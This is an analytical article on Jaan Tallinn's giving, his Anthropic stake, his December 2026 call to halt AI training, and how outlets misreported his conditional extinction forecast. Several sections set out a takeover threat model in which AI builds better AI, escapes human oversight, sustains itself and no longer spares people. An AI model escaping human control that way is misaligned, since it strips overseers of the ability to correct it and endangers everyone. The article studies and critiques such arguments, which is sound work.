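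Tallinn's own records make the Forbes total believable. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of Ether, so the minimum rose and fell with the currency in which he kept much of his wealth. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports grants of $22 million, against a minimum of $14.4 million based on a lowest price of $718.11. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million, against a minimum of $42 million, plus $2 million for administration and for software to manage his giving. Those two years alone account for more than half of the Forbes figure, and the amount for either year is far more than the total of about $1.1 million that Hvistendahl reported for three institutes in 2018.

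These are his own figures, but he published the formula in advance and reported his giving against it each year, which makes them easier to check than a total given to a reporter. The formula had a large gap because it tied his minimum giving to Ether and not to his Anthropic shares, so the minimum would not have risen however much those shares gained.

The pledge ran until the end of 2024, but he kept giving. He made over $4 million in grants in the first three months of 2025 and promised at least $10 million for that year's round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants. When a reader asked in the comments whether he had an end-game plan for his giving, he replied "no plan". He said he was unsure how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

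Anthropic's founders have been more definite. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The same share of Tallinn's stake at the first day's close would be about $14.6 billion, more than 100 times what Forbes said he had given. But the founders have yet to fulfil that pledge, and Tallinn had been giving for more than a decade before their shares had a market price. He also told Manifold in 2026 that it is easier to be sure a grant will have an effect than to be sure the effect will be good. Spending $14 billion quickly on research that also makes AI more capable could do harm. That risk is a reason to spend carefully, but it doesn't explain why he could not say what share he means to give.

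### From donor to investor

Popular Science introduced Tallinn in 2018 as someone who pays to prevent a disaster, and Kahn's 2020 headline was about his fear. Semafor put his investments first in 2023, and by September 2026 the focus was the contrast between his fear and his investments. The headline of Delovye Vedomosti's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) summed up the Wall Street Journal's profile as being about a man earning billions from a technology he himself fears. The accompanying caption gave his double-digit estimate of the chance of extinction, which dates from 2011. In April he had told Hsu's programme that humanity would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something" in a hypothetical world where he stopped working on the problem, but he would not give a figure for the actual world.

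Part of the new framing is inaccurate. "Earning" suggests income, but most of the billions are the estimated value of unsold shares. According to the Forbes.kz headline, Anthropic made him a billionaire, but Semafor already called him one in 2023, and Kahn quoted an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019, before Anthropic existed. An account that starts with the shares also leaves out his reasons for buying them, which he described in public long before the shares made him Estonia's richest person.

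Still, any article about him should mention the holding prominently. Tallinn told Hsu's programme that financial interest is the most obvious reason for people to dismiss the dangers of AI, and paraphrased Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it. By that standard his warnings gain some credibility, because rules that slowed the whole industry could cost him billions. But when he calls Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory, he is praising the company in which most of his fortune is invested, so readers have good reason to look for support from someone who owns none of it.

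## The BBC interview of December 2026 and how other outlets retold it

Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that companies should stop training new AI models, just over two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), the BBC released a clip on Saturday 5 December and planned to publish the full interview the next day. Reporters who covered the interview on Saturday had therefore not yet seen all of it.

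The fullest reports largely agree on his words. He expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. He sees "increased awareness among the governments", but The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) quotes him adding that "they're still like nowhere". He thinks no government has realised what will happen in the next few years "unless they do something about it". He said AI is helping to build more AI, and Dina quotes him concluding, "That process needs to stop." He said people could keep using current models in the meantime.

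He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The example fits his argument poorly, because blocking a model's release does not stop the process he objects to. The company can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one. The decision does show that the American government will overrule a leading AI company, which any halt would require.

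### From faster research to extinction

Tallinn had explained more of his reasoning in April on Manifold, in the interview *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. Its chapter list shows under six minutes on "self-sustaining AI" and about 33 on the global race. Across the two interviews, Tallinn argues that AI speeds up the making of better AI, while people do less and less of the work and lose control of it. Eventually, he says, AI can maintain and improve itself without people, and they die out, as other species have when they got in the way of a stronger one.

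He argues at length for one part of this, that companies will not stop by themselves because competition leaves them little choice. But that doesn't explain why they would lose control of what they build, since a company racing for customers still wants a product that follows instructions. The Express Tribune reports his warning that AI could outpace human oversight but gives no evidence for it. Better support had already come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. An employee has little to gain from admitting this, though the lack of a plan today doesn't prove that nobody will find one.

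Tallinn mostly asserts the next step. On Manifold he describes an AI that can "build its own infrastructure" and for which humans "might be too slow". Today AI depends on people who mine copper, run chip factories and repair power lines. Robots may take over that work, but progress in writing software is a poor guide to when. "The next few years" is therefore a much bolder forecast for self-sustaining AI than for AI that does most of the research in a laboratory. The timing matters because an AI that still needs people to keep the electricity on has a reason to keep them alive.

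His last step rests on a comparison with the species that humans have driven extinct. Like his earlier comparison with felled trees, it doesn't establish what the stronger party would value. An AI that no longer depends on people has one less reason to spare them, but that doesn't give it a reason to harm them. His 2018 argument, that a machine has no reason of its own to keep the planet at a temperature people can survive, would support this step better.

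### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

The claim about research is the easiest to check. On 20 November the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), which tracks models' "time horizons" on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

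At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. After three years it would have doubled ten times, to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Tallinn's word "exponentially" fits this growth, though nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, and a model that succeeds half the time needs someone to catch its failures.

They don't justify his causal claim. Abilities could double every 3.6 months because companies keep buying more chips. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon,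 to more computing power and organisational investment.

A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true if research is getting harder. If each new improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and AI lets the same staff do twice as much, progress would continue at the old rate and AI would be a major cause of it.

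On speed, the October report deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on a measured index. The evidence from late 2026 therefore supports the claim that AI does much of the work of making AI, but only weakly supports the claim that this speeds up progress. The 88 per cent also suggests that people at DeepMind had not yet handed the work over. None of this is very reassuring, since a steady doubling every few months could produce dangerous systems without any acceleration.

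### The moratorium and Anthropic's delay

Five days before the clip appeared, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a much smaller pause. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As International Business Times points out, Amodei did not call for a moratorium.

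Tallinn wants governments to halt all training of new models while they and researchers develop stronger safeguards, whereas Amodei delayed one training run at one company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One reason the effect is so small is that other companies keep training.

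Another part of Amodei's announcement comes closer to Tallinn's concern. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks is short, but unlike a block on public release, the rule applies to AI building AI.

A government that adopted Tallinn's proposal would have to define "training", and the companies were arguing about related definitions that same week. According to Dina, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that this measure does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as coding. In his example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower prediction error than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 was better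 at mathematics and code. The limits would also bind Anthropic, which may give Kaplan a motive to object, but his example is still valid.

A moratorium on pretraining alone would let companies keep improving their existing models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the riskier path. A limit based on computing power could also miss a lot. A halt on training runs of 10²⁶ calculations or more would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026. Even if all training stopped, current models could still do research for use when it resumed, unless the rules forbade that too.

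### Critics and ministers

The BBC set Tallinn's warning beside several objections. Some critics regard dire predictions as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Axios reports that in September Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and many people took his post for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. This suspicion is a good reason not to take a seller's word for the danger, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. It also applies poorly to Tallinn, who was giving such warnings before Anthropic existed.

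Other critics think the biggest developers want rules that protect their lead. This objection has some force against a moratorium that leaves existing models on sale, because today's leaders, including Anthropic, would stay ahead for as long as it lasted. Governments would have to weigh that drawback against the danger, which it doesn't reduce. Daily Baltic adds that some people ask why the industry cannot regulate itself. Amodei's delay is a partial answer. One company did hold back, but the forecasters estimate that this gained the world only a few days.

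Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, appeared on the same programme and rejected a new AI law. Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*, reports that his main worry is that Britain might legislate and then lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, would lose its early access to American tools. The institute had found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, and it can't make such discoveries without access to the models. Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

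This is a serious objection to Britain acting alone, but Tallinn was addressing governments in general. If every country stopped training, there would be no newer models for Britain to lose. Reynolds also told the radio station LBC that a pause was not possible, partly because the leading firms are American, according to *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* (Methven, 2026). The blocked Anthropic release shows that the US government can restrain those firms when it wants to. It is much harder to say whether it would stop their training and whether China would do the same, so Reynolds's doubts on that point are reasonable.

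Only one of his replies concerned the forecast itself. On Sky News he called the risks "hyperbolic", which is an opinion, not an argument. Some of his colleagues were less dismissive. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had suggested a few days earlier that the possibility worried him. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

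Tallinn exaggerates if he means that no government has understood the warning. He has a stronger case about what governments have done, since neither Burnham's position nor Reynolds's would stop anyone from training a model. Burnham plans to push for international standards, including compulsory disclosure of risks, while Reynolds opposes a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

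### What the retellings changed

Tallinn made a conditional forecast, but several headlines left out the condition. The Express Tribune's said that AI "could cause human extinction within years", and The Brussels Times wrote only that he "fears" it. The Slovenian site Siol said in *Milijarder o umetni inteligenci* that humanity faces extinction. All three gave the condition just below the headline, but many people read no further. International Business Times included it in the headline with "Control AI Or Risk", and Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026) partly kept it with "AI without human control".

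Leaving out the "if" changes the reported risk as well as the tone. For example, someone who puts the risk at 90 per cent if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they act, and who thinks the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 50 per cent. A headline that gives only the 90 per cent figure makes the outcome look nearly settled, when the speaker was trying to persuade governments to change it.

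Methven's column for the left-wing British outlet Novara Media removed the condition from the quotation itself. It ended Tallinn's sentence about governments before "unless they do something about it", then supplied "Human extinction in the next few years" as what they have failed to realise. The prediction therefore reads as unconditional and appears to be in his own words.

Kitson (2026), in *Skype co-founder agrees that unregulated AI could destroy humanity*, kept the claim conditional but changed the condition to whether governments "fail to regulate" AI. Regulation is different from control. A law requiring labels on AI-generated pictures, for example, would regulate AI without helping to control a superintelligence.

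The News International put the condition in its headline but changed the timeframe. Its subheading says "the next five years", while the quotation further down says "the next few years". The change implies a deadline of December 2031 that Tallinn did not set, and people may count it against him if the world is still here in 2032. A forecaster can still fairly be criticised for a term as vague as "few".

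The worst error, in a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reversed Tallinn's proposal. The headline of *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn, "yapay zeka kontrol altına alınmazsa insanlığın yok olacağı"* (2026) correctly includes the "if", but the text says Tallinn stressed the need to speed up the development of AI models ("hızlandırılması gerektiğini"). The same sentence mentions the risks of AI developing without human intervention, so an attentive reader might suspect a mistake. It was probably a slip in translation or editing, because the agency's English report, which The Express Tribune carried, says he asked governments to halt training temporarily.
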